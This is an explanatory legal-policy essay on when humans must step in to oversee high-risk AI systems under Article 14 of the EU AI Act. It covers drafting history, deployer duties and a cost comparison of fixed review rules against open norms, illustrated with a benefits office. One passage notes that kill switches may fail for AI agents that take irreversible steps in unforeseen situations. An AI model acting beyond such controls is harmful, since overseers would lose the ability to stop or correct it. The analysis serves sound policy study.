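# When must a human step in? Triggers for human intervention in high-risk AI systems

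## What the AI Act says about human oversight and what it leaves unsaid

In AI regulation, human oversight means that people watch an AI system while it runs and can correct its results or stop it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires such oversight for a large class of systems. The companies that build these systems must make sure that a person can follow the system's operation, reject an output and halt the system. The Act is far less specific about when a person should do so. It specifies hardly any event, score or interval that requires someone to review a case, so it gives a hospital or benefits office little guidance on how often staff must check the system.

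The oversight requirement covers high-risk AI systems. Broadly, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices. A system is also generally high-risk if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas of Annex III, which include hiring, education, public benefits, policing and the courts.

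The provider and the deployer share the duties. The provider builds a system, or commissions someone else to build it, and brings it to market or into use under its own name or trademark. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces both definitions from Article 3. The Act describes the individuals who do the watching only as natural persons to whom someone has assigned human oversight; "overseer" is a convenient short name.

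A public office might use an AI system to score 10,000 applications for financial aid a month. The score determines whether an applicant gets money unless someone at the office steps in. The office is the deployer, the software company that sold it the system is the provider, and the caseworker the office assigns to monitor the system is the overseer. How many of the 10,000 files must the overseer open?

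For now she has no duty under the Act to open any. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Parliament and Council explained in its recitals that technical standards and national supervisory structures were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules now apply to Annex III systems, including the aid office's, from 2 December 2027, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. They apply to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, the central provision on oversight.

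### Gates and switches

Writers on AI usually describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". These terms are so loose that the same phrase can describe someone who labels training data and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring tool. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead define the terms causally. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it.

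The dividing line falls between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the person does nothing, the decision therefore stands at level 6 but not at level 5. In the aid office, a caseworker who must sign every refusal is a gate, even if she is bored. She is a switch if the refusals go out at six each evening unless she holds one back.

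Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of oversight by when a person can intervene. In synchronous oversight, the person can still change a decision before it takes effect. This doesn't have to happen in real time. An office that holds its scores overnight for a batch check has synchronous oversight with a delay, because it can correct a score before the decision letter arrives. In asynchronous oversight, the person intervenes afterwards. For example, a caseworker reads last week's logs, finds refusals that look wrong, and has the settings changed for next week. In anticipatory oversight, someone sets limits on what the system may do before it acts, watches how it behaves, and revises the limits. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver has no time to object, but a person can adjust the sensitivity of the braking beforehand.

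On this account, only the synchronous mode can change the decision at hand. Baum and Laux describe asynchronous oversight as aimed at the system's future behaviour. Their scheme therefore has no obvious place for the ordinary act of correcting a single decision after it took effect, as when a caseworker at the aid office reopens an old refusal after a complaint and pays the arrears.

The causal test helps determine when a person must step in. Every new case triggers a gate, but a switch needs a rule for which cases to review. Whoever writes that rule is already exercising anticipatory oversight over all future cases.

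Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring oversight on the loop. They define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, and who is in a position to do so. A caseworker who clicks "approve" 10,000 times a month without reading is in the loop but does not oversee the system. They make the same complaint about the usual reading of the EU's data protection rule on solely automated decisions. They accept that one person may both approve decisions and oversee the system, but in that case they recommend a further layer in which someone independent looks at patterns across cases. They leave open here how much risk reduction counts as substantial, arguing that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

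### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). This is a requirement on the product, but the paragraph gives no measure of "effectively". According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), that is a problem for anyone who has to certify a system, because an assessor can check documentation, cybersecurity or the accuracy of outputs against standards and quality thresholds, while effective oversight does not easily fit that kind of test.

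Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. The paragraph particularly concerns risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A lawyer can cite it to argue for more review, but it does not itself require any review.

Paragraph 3 comes closest to a sliding scale, because it requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the aid office, the provider might build in a screen that holds back every score near the cut-off until a caseworker has seen it, or have the deployer set up a rota of caseworkers who sample files each Friday. Either measure would contain a trigger.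 But a provider could also supply a well-designed dashboard and a manual on how to read it, with no rule on when to check the dashboard, and still claim to satisfy paragraph 3.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, set the output aside, and stop the system. This duty to enable overseers does not require them to override the system, or even to look at it. Paragraph 4 therefore secures the means of intervention but does not specify a trigger for it.

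Point (d) shows this most clearly. The overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Because this wording covers every situation, it does not single out any that call for intervention.

Point (a) comes closest in the paragraph to setting a trigger. The overseer must be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". These are events, and "addressing" them implies taking action. But an anomaly is a departure from some baseline, and point (a) does not specify the baseline or how large the departure must be.

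Article 13 can fill part of this gap. It requires the provider to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy that a deployer can expect, along with known circumstances that may affect it. "Unexpected performance" could then mean performance below the stated level. Suppose the aid office's instructions put accuracy at 95 percent. In a month with 10,000 applications, the office should expect about 500 wrong scores. If it finds 540, that may be chance or the start of a fault. The Act does not specify how many wrong scores should lead the caseworker to raise the alarm, or how many files she has to check to find out how many there were. The near-trigger therefore depends on a review that the paragraph does not require.

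Point (e) requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes why this is difficult for AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if people can anticipate and specify those events beforehand, and an agent in a novel situation will often encounter events that nobody listed. There may also be no safe state to return to once an agent has taken irreversible steps. An aid-scoring system is much simpler, with one kind of output and a paper trail, so its provider has less excuse for not specifying the events.

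Paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, is the exception. Such identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The deployer may take no action or decision on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and it fully specifies when humans must step in, because they must review every identification on which the deployer wants to act, with no threshold. The rule applies to the deployer somewhat indirectly, since the paragraph formally describes what the provider's oversight measures have to ensure.

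The same paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. Article 26(10) still forbids law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of a "post-remote" system, which searches recorded material instead of a live feed. A person must therefore contribute something before such a decision, but the Act does not specify how many people must be involved or what they must check.

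### The recital and the duties around Article 14

Recital 73 of the Act's preamble, which explains Article 14, does mention timing. It calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, that guide and inform overseers so that they can decide "whether, when and how to intervene". The drafters evidently saw timing as a separate decision, which they left to the overseer, and they asked the provider to equip her to make it. A recital helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duty of its own, and even if this one were binding, it would not require anyone to specify in advance when an overseer must intervene.

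The provider's measures reach the deployer through the instructions for use. Under paragraph 3(d) of the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must contain the oversight measures referred to in Article 14, including technical aids for interpreting outputs. They must also set out known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A conscientious provider could turn each of these into a trigger for human intervention. If the aid system performs badly on self-employed applicants, for example, the instructions could require a caseworker to read every such file. The Act requires the provider to disclose the weakness but not to include that instruction.

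The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. In the 2024 wording, paragraph 1 requires them to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 3 leaves them free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the oversight measures indicated by the provider. None of these paragraphs specifies when a review must take place, but paragraph 1 covers any review that the instructions require.

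Paragraph 5 does set a trigger for intervention. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may lead it to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Suspension applies to the whole system, so the aid office would have to stop all scoring, not just re-examine a doubtful file. The trigger is vague, however, because "reason to consider" could mean three similar complaints in a week or a finished statistical audit. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it sets no level of either at which use must be suspended. The aid office will also hesitate to switch off a tool that gives 10,000 people a month their answers, and without a numerical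 threshold it can easily defend the delay.

The same paragraph requires the deployer to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. A batch of discriminatory refusals might therefore qualify. The deployer would then have to report it, but would know to do so only if somebody had looked at the refusals. For banks and other financial institutions, the Act treats compliance with the governance rules of financial law as enough to meet the monitoring duty.

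Finally, the European Commission's *Article 27*, in the 2024 wording, requires public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of certain other Annex III systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The aid office is a public body, so it must describe how it implements the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use", what it will do if a risk materialises, and what complaint mechanism it has. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update the assessment if any element changes during use. An authority reading the description could notice that it mentions no occasion for review, but Article 27 does not make that omission a defect.

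| Provision | Who must act | What the duty is | Occasion for a person to look or act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | None |
| Article 14(2) | Nobody; states the aim | Prevent or minimise risks | None |
| Article 14(3) | Provider | Build in measures, or identify them for the deployer, in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | None |
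| Article 14(4)(a) | Provider | Enable overseers to monitor, and to detect and address anomalies | An anomaly, with no measure of one |
| Article 14(4)(b), (c) | Provider | Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias and interpret outputs | None |
| Article 14(4)(d), (e) | Provider | Enable overseers to override an output or stop the system | None |
| Article 14(5) | Provider, through its measures; binds the deployer's use | Ensure that two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification | Before any action on the identification; exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum |
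| Recital 73 | Provider; explanatory only | Supply mechanisms that inform the overseer's decision | Left to the overseer |
| Article 13(3)(d) | Provider | Set out the oversight measures in the instructions | Only if the provider writes one |
| Article 26(1) | Deployer | Use the system according to the instructions | Only if the instructions contain one |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign competent, trained and supported overseers | None |
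| Article 26(3) | Nobody; preserves freedom | Deployers organise their own resources | None |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor, inform, suspend | Reason to consider that use may present a risk; a serious incident requires a report |
| Article 26(10) | Law enforcement authorities | Take no adverse legal decision solely on post-remote biometric output | Before such a decision |
| Article 27(1)(e) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Describe how they implement oversight | None |

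### Whether deployers have to carry out the provider's measures

The table assumes that a provider's instructions bind the deployer, which Gardhouse and colleagues dispute. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions, but argue that this general obligation "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as passive observation plus suspension, and the only explicit oversight duty they find for deployers is to appoint competent people. They conclude that providers must design for oversight and explain how to do it, while deployers need not carry it out. If they are right, deployers would not have to act on a provider's list of triggers, however good it was.

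The wording of Article 26 does not support so strong a claim. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6". Paragraph 3 concerns human oversight measures, and Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to include those measures. Paragraph 3 protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". It is hard to read this freedom to decide how to implement a measure as freedom to leave it out. Gardhouse and colleagues cite paragraph 3 only in support of the competence requirement and do not discuss its phrase about implementing the provider's measures.

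Krzysztof Wojdyło, a practising lawyer at Wardyński & Partners, follows the same chain in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* but reaches the opposite conclusion, that deployers must ensure oversight. He still calls it an essential defect of the Act that no provision explicitly tells them to ensure effective oversight during use, and he drafts the missing sentence himself. He admits that Article 26(2), read literally, may only settle who should oversee a system if anyone does. He also sees that Article 14(5), by requiring verification for biometric systems as an exception, could suggest that oversight is voluntary elsewhere. He rejects that reading because Recital 66 calls the requirements necessary to mitigate risk, Article 26(1) carries the provider's measures over to the deployer, and Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they implement the measures, which would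 be odd if they could skip them.

Wojdyło's reading fits the text better, but it has a weakness that he acknowledges. A careless provider may leave oversight out of the instructions, and then the deployer has nothing to follow. He argues that the Act's purpose still creates a duty, but a duty derived from purpose alone will be vague on every practical point, especially timing. Gardhouse and colleagues' concern also partly remains, because the duty depends on what the instructions say. Instructions that tell the aid office to have a caseworker review each refusal before it is sent specify when a human must step in, whereas instructions that only explain how caseworkers can open and change a score require the office only to keep that option available. Courts have not yet had a breach of Article 26 to rule on because its duties do not apply until December 2027.

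### All 10,000 files, or only the complaints

Suppose the aid office has the second, less detailed kind of instructions, and its manager asks two lawyers how many applications the caseworkers have to look at.

One lawyer answers that they must look at all of them, citing Article 14(4)(d), under which the overseer must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the output. In the lawyer's view, a caseworker who has never seen a file cannot make that decision. Wojdyło's analysis develops this argument furthest. He argues that if an output's effects are irreversible, the only way to comply with point (d) is to have a person decide each case before the effect occurs. His example is a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches misbehaving. A removed student cannot sit the exam again, so the overseer has to know of every removal beforehand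 and have time to judge it. The lawyer applies this to aid. If a family loses its flat in the two months it takes to correct a wrong refusal, paying the arrears does not get the flat back.

This reading requires a lot of staff time. If a caseworker needs ten minutes per file, 10,000 files a month take about 1,670 hours, the full working time of ten or eleven people. Wojdyło accepts that real oversight may reduce efficiency in systems built to process huge numbers of cases quickly, and he warns against using the word "appropriate" in Article 14(4) as an excuse for dropping a measure. If each file needed the overseer's approval, she would also become a gate, although Wojdyło classifies this arrangement as "on the loop". An overseer who spends full days reviewing files at ten minutes each could easily end up approving without judging, the danger that Baum and Laux describe.

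The other lawyer answers that nobody has to look at anything until an applicant complains, since the office can reverse a refusal by granting the aid and paying what it owes. For reversible outputs, Wojdyło thinks it is permissible to review only selected cases after the event, and gives as an example the results that the person concerned has challenged. Several provisions are consistent with this view. Article 26(11) obliges the office to inform applicants that it uses a high-risk system on them, so they have some reason to know that a machine was involved. Under Article 27, the office is expected to have a complaint mechanism. Article 14(3) calls for proportionate oversight, and Article 26(3) leaves the office to organise it. And where the legislator wanted people to confirm every output, in Article 14(5), it said so explicitly.

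The second answer is more open to objection. Complaints come from applicants who understand that something went wrong and make the effort to say so, and hardly anyone complains about a grant they should not have received. An office that opens only contested files will therefore learn little about its error rate, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to monitor in Article 26(5) and the aim of detecting anomalies in Article 14(4)(a). Wojdyło adds that periodic tests of selected results, challenged or not, would be best practice, though he does not call them a duty. The lawyer could reply that the office can monitor the system through monthly totals, such as the share of refusals or the average score, without opening any files, and that the Act does not rule this out.

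Much of the disagreement is about whether a refusal counts as reversed if the office corrects it later. The office records it as reversed, but whether it is reversed for the applicant depends on what happened in the meantime, which the office often will not know. Article 14(4)(d) uses the word "reverse" without addressing this. The provider could settle the question with one line in the instructions for use requiring a caseworker to read each refusal before the letter goes out, but Article 13 does not oblige it to include that line.

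## Why the legislator did not say when people must intervene

In the papers they produced while drafting the AI Act, the Commission and the Council defended flexible wording in general but hardly discussed the timing of human review. Any account of why Article 14 lacks a trigger is therefore partly a reconstruction.

### Detail as a matter for standards

EU product laws rarely contain that kind of detail. Under the New Legislative Framework, the legislator states essential requirements, meaning results that a product must achieve, and technical standards supply ways of achieving them. The EU turned to this approach in 1985, after years of slow attempts to agree on technical details law by law, and overhauled it under its present name in 2008. EU toy law, for example, requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale, but gives no dimensions. The dimensions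 come from a European standard, under which a part fails if it fits inside a test cylinder about 32 millimetres wide.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, describes the same route for AI. Article 14 is one of the essential requirements. In May 2023 the Commission adopted a standardisation request covering ten topics, including human oversight, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC accepted. Committees then draft the standards by consensus. The Commission assesses each finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the system as meeting the legal requirements it covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may choose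 not to follow the standard, but must then justify its own solution.

In the memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the European Commission wrote that the precise technical solutions could come from standards, other specifications or the provider's own engineering judgement. It called this flexibility "particularly important" because it let providers take account of technical progress. On this view, Article 14 sets no trigger for human intervention because such technical details are left to standards and providers.

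The comparison with toys is limited because an inspector can measure a toy's final dimensions at the factory, while whether a caseworker opens a file depends on what the aid office does months after buying the system. The presumption of conformity covers the provider's system, not how the office uses it, so a standard affects the office only through the provider's instructions for use.

A standard may not contain the missing number either. The JRC insists that a document containing only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, and it expects the oversight standard to set out how providers select, implement and test their measures. But it doubts that anyone can "anticipate and exhaustively prescribe oversight measures for every AI system". If the committees agree, they will pass the question of timing, which the legislator left to them, on to the provider, who has no clear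 duty to answer it.

Some critics also object to the committees themselves. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, a comparison of the Act's drafts, point out that consumer organisations are missing from private standard-setting. Their absence may matter little when a committee sets the width of a test cylinder. It matters more when the committee decides how many refusals of financial aid a public office may send out without anyone reading them, because that number determines how much wrongful hardship the office may cause to save staff time. A technical committee has no special claim to decide that. The Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" itself as a fallback, but during the negotiations the Council of the EU (2022) rewrote the relevant article to limit the Commission's discretion to do so.

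### One article for insulin pumps and border control

Article 14 also has to cover very different systems. An AI-controlled insulin pump might adjust a patient's dose every five minutes, even during sleep, and a rule that woke the patient for each adjustment would defeat the pump's purpose. A hiring tool may rank a few dozen applicants over several weeks, so a manager could easily read every file. Border officers have people waiting in front of them. No single review rate makes sense for all three, and Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" where a narrower law might set a number.

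In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a compilation of member states' comments on the proposal, Denmark called for a technology-neutral and proportionate framework in which obligations depend on the level of possible harm. In the same comment, it asked for rules that were "clear and operational". The final Article 14 comes much closer to meeting the first request than the second.

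A stronger version of the argument goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose ethics guidelines the Commission drew on. Griesel and Matschak report that the group regarded human oversight as one safeguard among several, so that intensive testing could make up for weaker supervision. The right amount of review would then depend on the system's accuracy. Suppose one office's aid system scores 95 percent of files correctly and another's scores 99.5 percent correctly. If the law required both offices to review 1,000 randomly chosen files a month, at ten minutes a file, each would spend about 167 hours on the task. The first office would find about 50 errors and the second about five.

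This is a good reason not to put one number into the law, but the legislator avoided the problem elsewhere in the Act. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, so every provider must set its own figure. The same wording already appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise text on Articles 8 to 15. A similar sentence in Article 14 could have required every provider to define in advance when a person must review an output. The maker of the pump might have chosen a run of low glucose readings, and the maker of the hiring tool might have chosen every rejection.

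The legislator could also have set different rules for different areas of use. Annex III already sorts systems into eight areas, and Article 14(5) requires a fixed check for remote biometric identification. Griesel and Matschak, borrowing a phrase from the European Law Institute, think the legislator missed a chance to provide "specific rules on frequency, scope or human involvement in certain sectors". They add that proportionality should leave less room here than usual, because every system under Article 14 is already high-risk.

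### What the drafts said

The idea of naming occasions for review predates the first draft of the Act. The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 listed several possible forms of oversight. In some uses, an output would have no effect until a person had reviewed and validated it. For example, only a human would be allowed to refuse social security benefits. In other uses, such as credit card applications, the output would take effect at once and a person could review it later. A system might also have built-in limits and hand the decision to a person when it reached one. If the first example had become law, the aid office would know that its caseworkers must decide every refusal.

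Part of this thinking appears in a working draft of the European Commission's *Regulation on a European approach for artificial intelligence* (2021), which a French legal website reposted with the drafters' bracketed notes still in it. The copy is unofficial, so it is weaker evidence than the published proposal. Its article on oversight requires that staff who detect signs of anomalies "can timely and meaningfully intervene to address them". This ties intervention to an event without specifying how large the anomaly must be. Under the next article, high-risk systems would have had to indicate when they did not meet their declared level of accuracy, so that the user could take appropriate measures. An aid system with a declared accuracy of 95 percent would have had to report a month in which it reached only 94.6 percent. That is close to a measurable trigger, although the system could detect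 its own errors only if somebody checked files.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contains neither clause. Providers had to declare accuracy levels in the instructions, but the system no longer had to report a shortfall. Overseers had to be able to monitor the system so that signs of anomalies "can be detected and addressed as soon as possible", which sets a speed but does not define an anomaly. The proposal did include the two-person check on biometric identifications, which the oversight article of the working draft lacks.

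The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, skipped Articles 8 to 22 "due to time constraints" in its first compromise text, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The French presidency took up Article 14, on human oversight, in January 2022 and explained its changes in a Council note. It reworded paragraph 4 to make clear that providers carry the technical duties and to keep those duties from becoming "too excessive" in a given situation. The presidency also changed the Commission's "as appropriate" to "as appropriate and proportionate", and added "separately" to the two-person check to make it effective. These changes made the two-person check, the only fixed occasion for review, stricter and gave providers more discretion elsewhere.

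In June 2023, Parliament adopted amendments whose core, according to Griesel and Matschak, was a proportionality test in the first paragraph of Article 14. Parliament also wanted an exception to the stop button requirement where human interference would increase the risks or harm performance. Switching off an automated monitor of vital signs during an operation, for example, could kill the patient. The negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission moved the proportionality test to paragraph 3 and dropped the exception, a decision that Griesel and Matschak find hard to understand.

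The negotiators also rejected an amendment relevant to the dispute over whether deployers have to carry out the provider's measures. Parliament had proposed that deployers "shall implement human oversight" under Article 14 to the extent that they control the system. The final Act requires them only to assign oversight to competent, trained and supported people. Gardhouse and colleagues could cite this as a sign that the negotiators considered an explicit duty and decided against it. The rejection makes Wojdyło's reading somewhat harder to defend, though he could answer that the negotiators may have thought the duty redundant, since deployers must follow the instructions for use anyway.

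In the final text, which the European Commission reproduces, even "as soon as possible" has gone.

| Version | Wording that bears on timing | Occasion on which a person must review or act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission White Paper, February 2020 | A person validates some outputs first; the system hands over at built-in limits | Examples only, among them refusals of social security benefits |
| Working draft, before the proposal | Staff can intervene on detecting signs of anomalies; the system reports when its accuracy falls short | A sign of an anomaly or a shortfall in accuracy, with no size |
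| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Detect and address anomalies "as soon as possible" | Two people check each biometric identification before use |
| Council presidency text, January 2022 | Measures "appropriate and proportionate" | The same check, now "separately" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Oversight proportionate to risk; an exception to the stop button | No new occasion among the amendments that Griesel and Matschak describe |
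| Final Act, 2024 | Measures "commensurate with" risk, autonomy and context | The two-person check, with exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum |

The drafters clearly knew of the alternative, since the Commission used a benefits office as one of its examples in 2020. Cost seems to be part of the reason they did not pursue it. The Commission wrote in its memorandum that its preferred option "keeps compliance costs to a minimum", and it estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs 40 euros, 8,000 euros pays for 200 hours, enough to read 1,200 of the 120,000 files the aid office handles each year. The Commission can hardly have expected a person to read every file.

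### No agreed measure of effective oversight

Even a legislator willing to require more review would have had trouble deciding how often a caseworker must check. The legislator would have needed some idea of how many errors the caseworker catches at a given rate of checking, and how quickly the caseworker's attention fades. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes how assessors struggle with such questions, and Baum and Laux argue that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". In its brief, written shortly after the EU adopted the Act, the JRC was still asking the standards committees to define the criteria for testing whether oversight measures work.

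The drafts show the same uncertainty on a smaller point, how well overseers must understand the system. The Commission wanted them to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. Parliament asked for a sufficient understanding, and the final text asks for a proper understanding of the "relevant" ones. Griesel and Matschak read Parliament's change as acknowledging that complete understanding is hardly feasible where systems act partly on their own. The difficulty of defining how well an overseer must understand the system may also explain why the legislator did not specify how often she must look at its outputs.

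Setting a threshold requires evidence of this kind, but specifying an occasion for review requires much less. The two-person check contains no number derived from an experiment. Lawmakers judged that a false match could do enough harm to justify a check by two people, and the Council's note on the word "separately" cites no study. They could have made the same judgement about refusals of aid or rejections of job applicants, as legislators outside the AI Act have done for some automated decisions.

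The lack of evidence is also a reason to collect some. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the system's logs, including the identity of the people who verified the results. It has no such list for other high-risk systems, so it does not expressly require the aid office's system to record which scores a caseworker opened or changed. The JRC suggests that standards could add user actions and decisions to the logs. Without such records, the office could run its system for ten years and still be unable to tell a future legislator how often caseworkers reviewed or overrode its scores.

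### Who takes the blame

Some critics suspect that vague oversight rules are convenient for the institutions that use AI. The best-known case is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. He concluded that the research suggests people cannot do what these policies expect, since they rely on the algorithm when it is wrong and often overrule it when it is right. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the presence of a human reassures people, and that agencies and vendors can then avoid accountability for the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the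 technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The aid office shows why an open norm might make this worse. Suppose a family loses its flat after a wrong refusal. The office can point out that the caseworker had the training, the authority and a button to override the score. But she had 10,000 files that month and no rule about which to open. With a rule, she could have shown that she followed it and that it did not require her to open this file. Now she can only say that she did her best, and in hindsight it will always look as if she should have opened it.

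The Act places its legal duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the caseworker. Griesel and Matschak criticize much else in Article 14, but they agree that these two can ensure oversight most effectively. An office that gave one caseworker 10,000 files and no guidance would have trouble arguing that it had given her the support that Article 26 requires.

That protects the caseworker from the regulator, but not from her employer. The working draft would have protected her better, since it required that overseers be able to decide not to use the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The published proposal left these words out.

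Green's argument explains the effects of open wording better than it explains why the legislator chose it. Nothing in the drafting papers suggests that anybody wanted to shift blame, and legal habit, variety and cost explain the wording well enough. A precise trigger would not satisfy Green either. If people cannot judge the files that reach them, a rule that sends them the right files achieves little, and an office could defend itself by saying that it reviewed everything the law required. He proposes that, before adopting a system, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. The impact assessment under Article 27 goes a small part of the way, because it requires the aid office to describe its oversight measures, though not to show that they work.

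### When a precise rule pays for itself

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, offers a way to weigh these considerations against each other. Kaplow distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, from standards, which are open norms such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. His standards are unrelated to the technical standards of CEN and CENELEC. In his account, whoever writes a rule works out its content before anyone acts, while a court or authority works out the content of a standard afterwards, and until then everyone has to guess.

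A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to gather the facts and settle the details in advance, but less work to apply, because drivers, police and judges can look it up. Since a law is written once but may be applied many times, Kaplow concludes that the choice between a rule and a standard depends mainly on how often the law applies.

Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs 1,000,000 euros to work out a rule on which aid scores a caseworker must review, and 100,000 euros to write an open norm such as "review where appropriate". Deciding whether a file needs review then costs 2 euros per application under the rule and 20 euros under the open norm, because the caseworker has to think about it and perhaps ask a lawyer. Neither figure includes the cost of the review itself. The rule costs 900,000 euros more to write and saves 18 euros per application, so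 it breaks even at 900,000 / 18 = 50,000 applications. The aid office reaches that number in five months.

The example so far assumes that the rule fits every case. A real rule would sometimes fit badly, for example by sending harmless files to the caseworker or letting bad refusals through. If this happens in 5 percent of cases and costs 200 euros each time, the average cost is 10 euros per application. The saving per application then falls from 18 euros to 8, and the break-even point rises to 900,000 / 8 = 112,500 applications, a little over eleven months' work for the office.

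| Applications | Open norm | Rule that fits every case | Rule that fits 5 percent of cases badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one month) | €300,000 | €1,020,000 | €1,120,000 |
| 50,000 (five months) | €1,100,000 | €1,100,000 | €1,600,000 |
| 120,000 (one year) | €2,500,000 | €1,240,000 | €2,440,000 |

If the misfit costs 18 euros per application or more, the rule never recovers its cost, however many applications there are. But Kaplow points out that a rule can draw as many distinctions as a judge would, provided that someone pays to work them out. If the office spent another 500,000 euros on exceptions, say for self-employed applicants, and this cut the misfit cost from 10 euros to 2, the break-even point would fall to 1,400,000 / 16 = 87,500 applications.

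The open norm also has a misfit cost, which the table leaves out. A caseworker who has to decide for herself which files to open will get some of them wrong, and if her mistakes cost more than the rule's, the rule becomes the less expensive option before 50,000 applications. She may also never consider whether a file needs opening. The office then saves the 20 euros per file, and the open norm looks cheap in its accounts because the applicants bear the cost of the errors.

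Under most of these assumptions, rules are the better choice for high-volume scoring. This does not justify one rule for the whole Act, because no review rate suits both an insulin pump and a benefits office. Such a rule would apply millions of times, but the poor fit would probably cancel out the saving. The case for a rule depends on how often it applies to uses it fits. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system on 300 patients a year would need 167 years to reach 50,000 applications, and it would replace the system long before then. For such uses the open norm is the sensible choice, and Article 14 is about right.

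The provider is the natural party to write the rule for the aid system. If it sells the system to 20 offices of this size, they will together handle 200,000 applications a month and pass the break-even point in about a week. But the provider would pay for writing the rule while the offices got the savings, so it has little reason to write one unless buyers insist on it or a technical standard requires it.

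## Standards and official guidance that fill in the occasions for review

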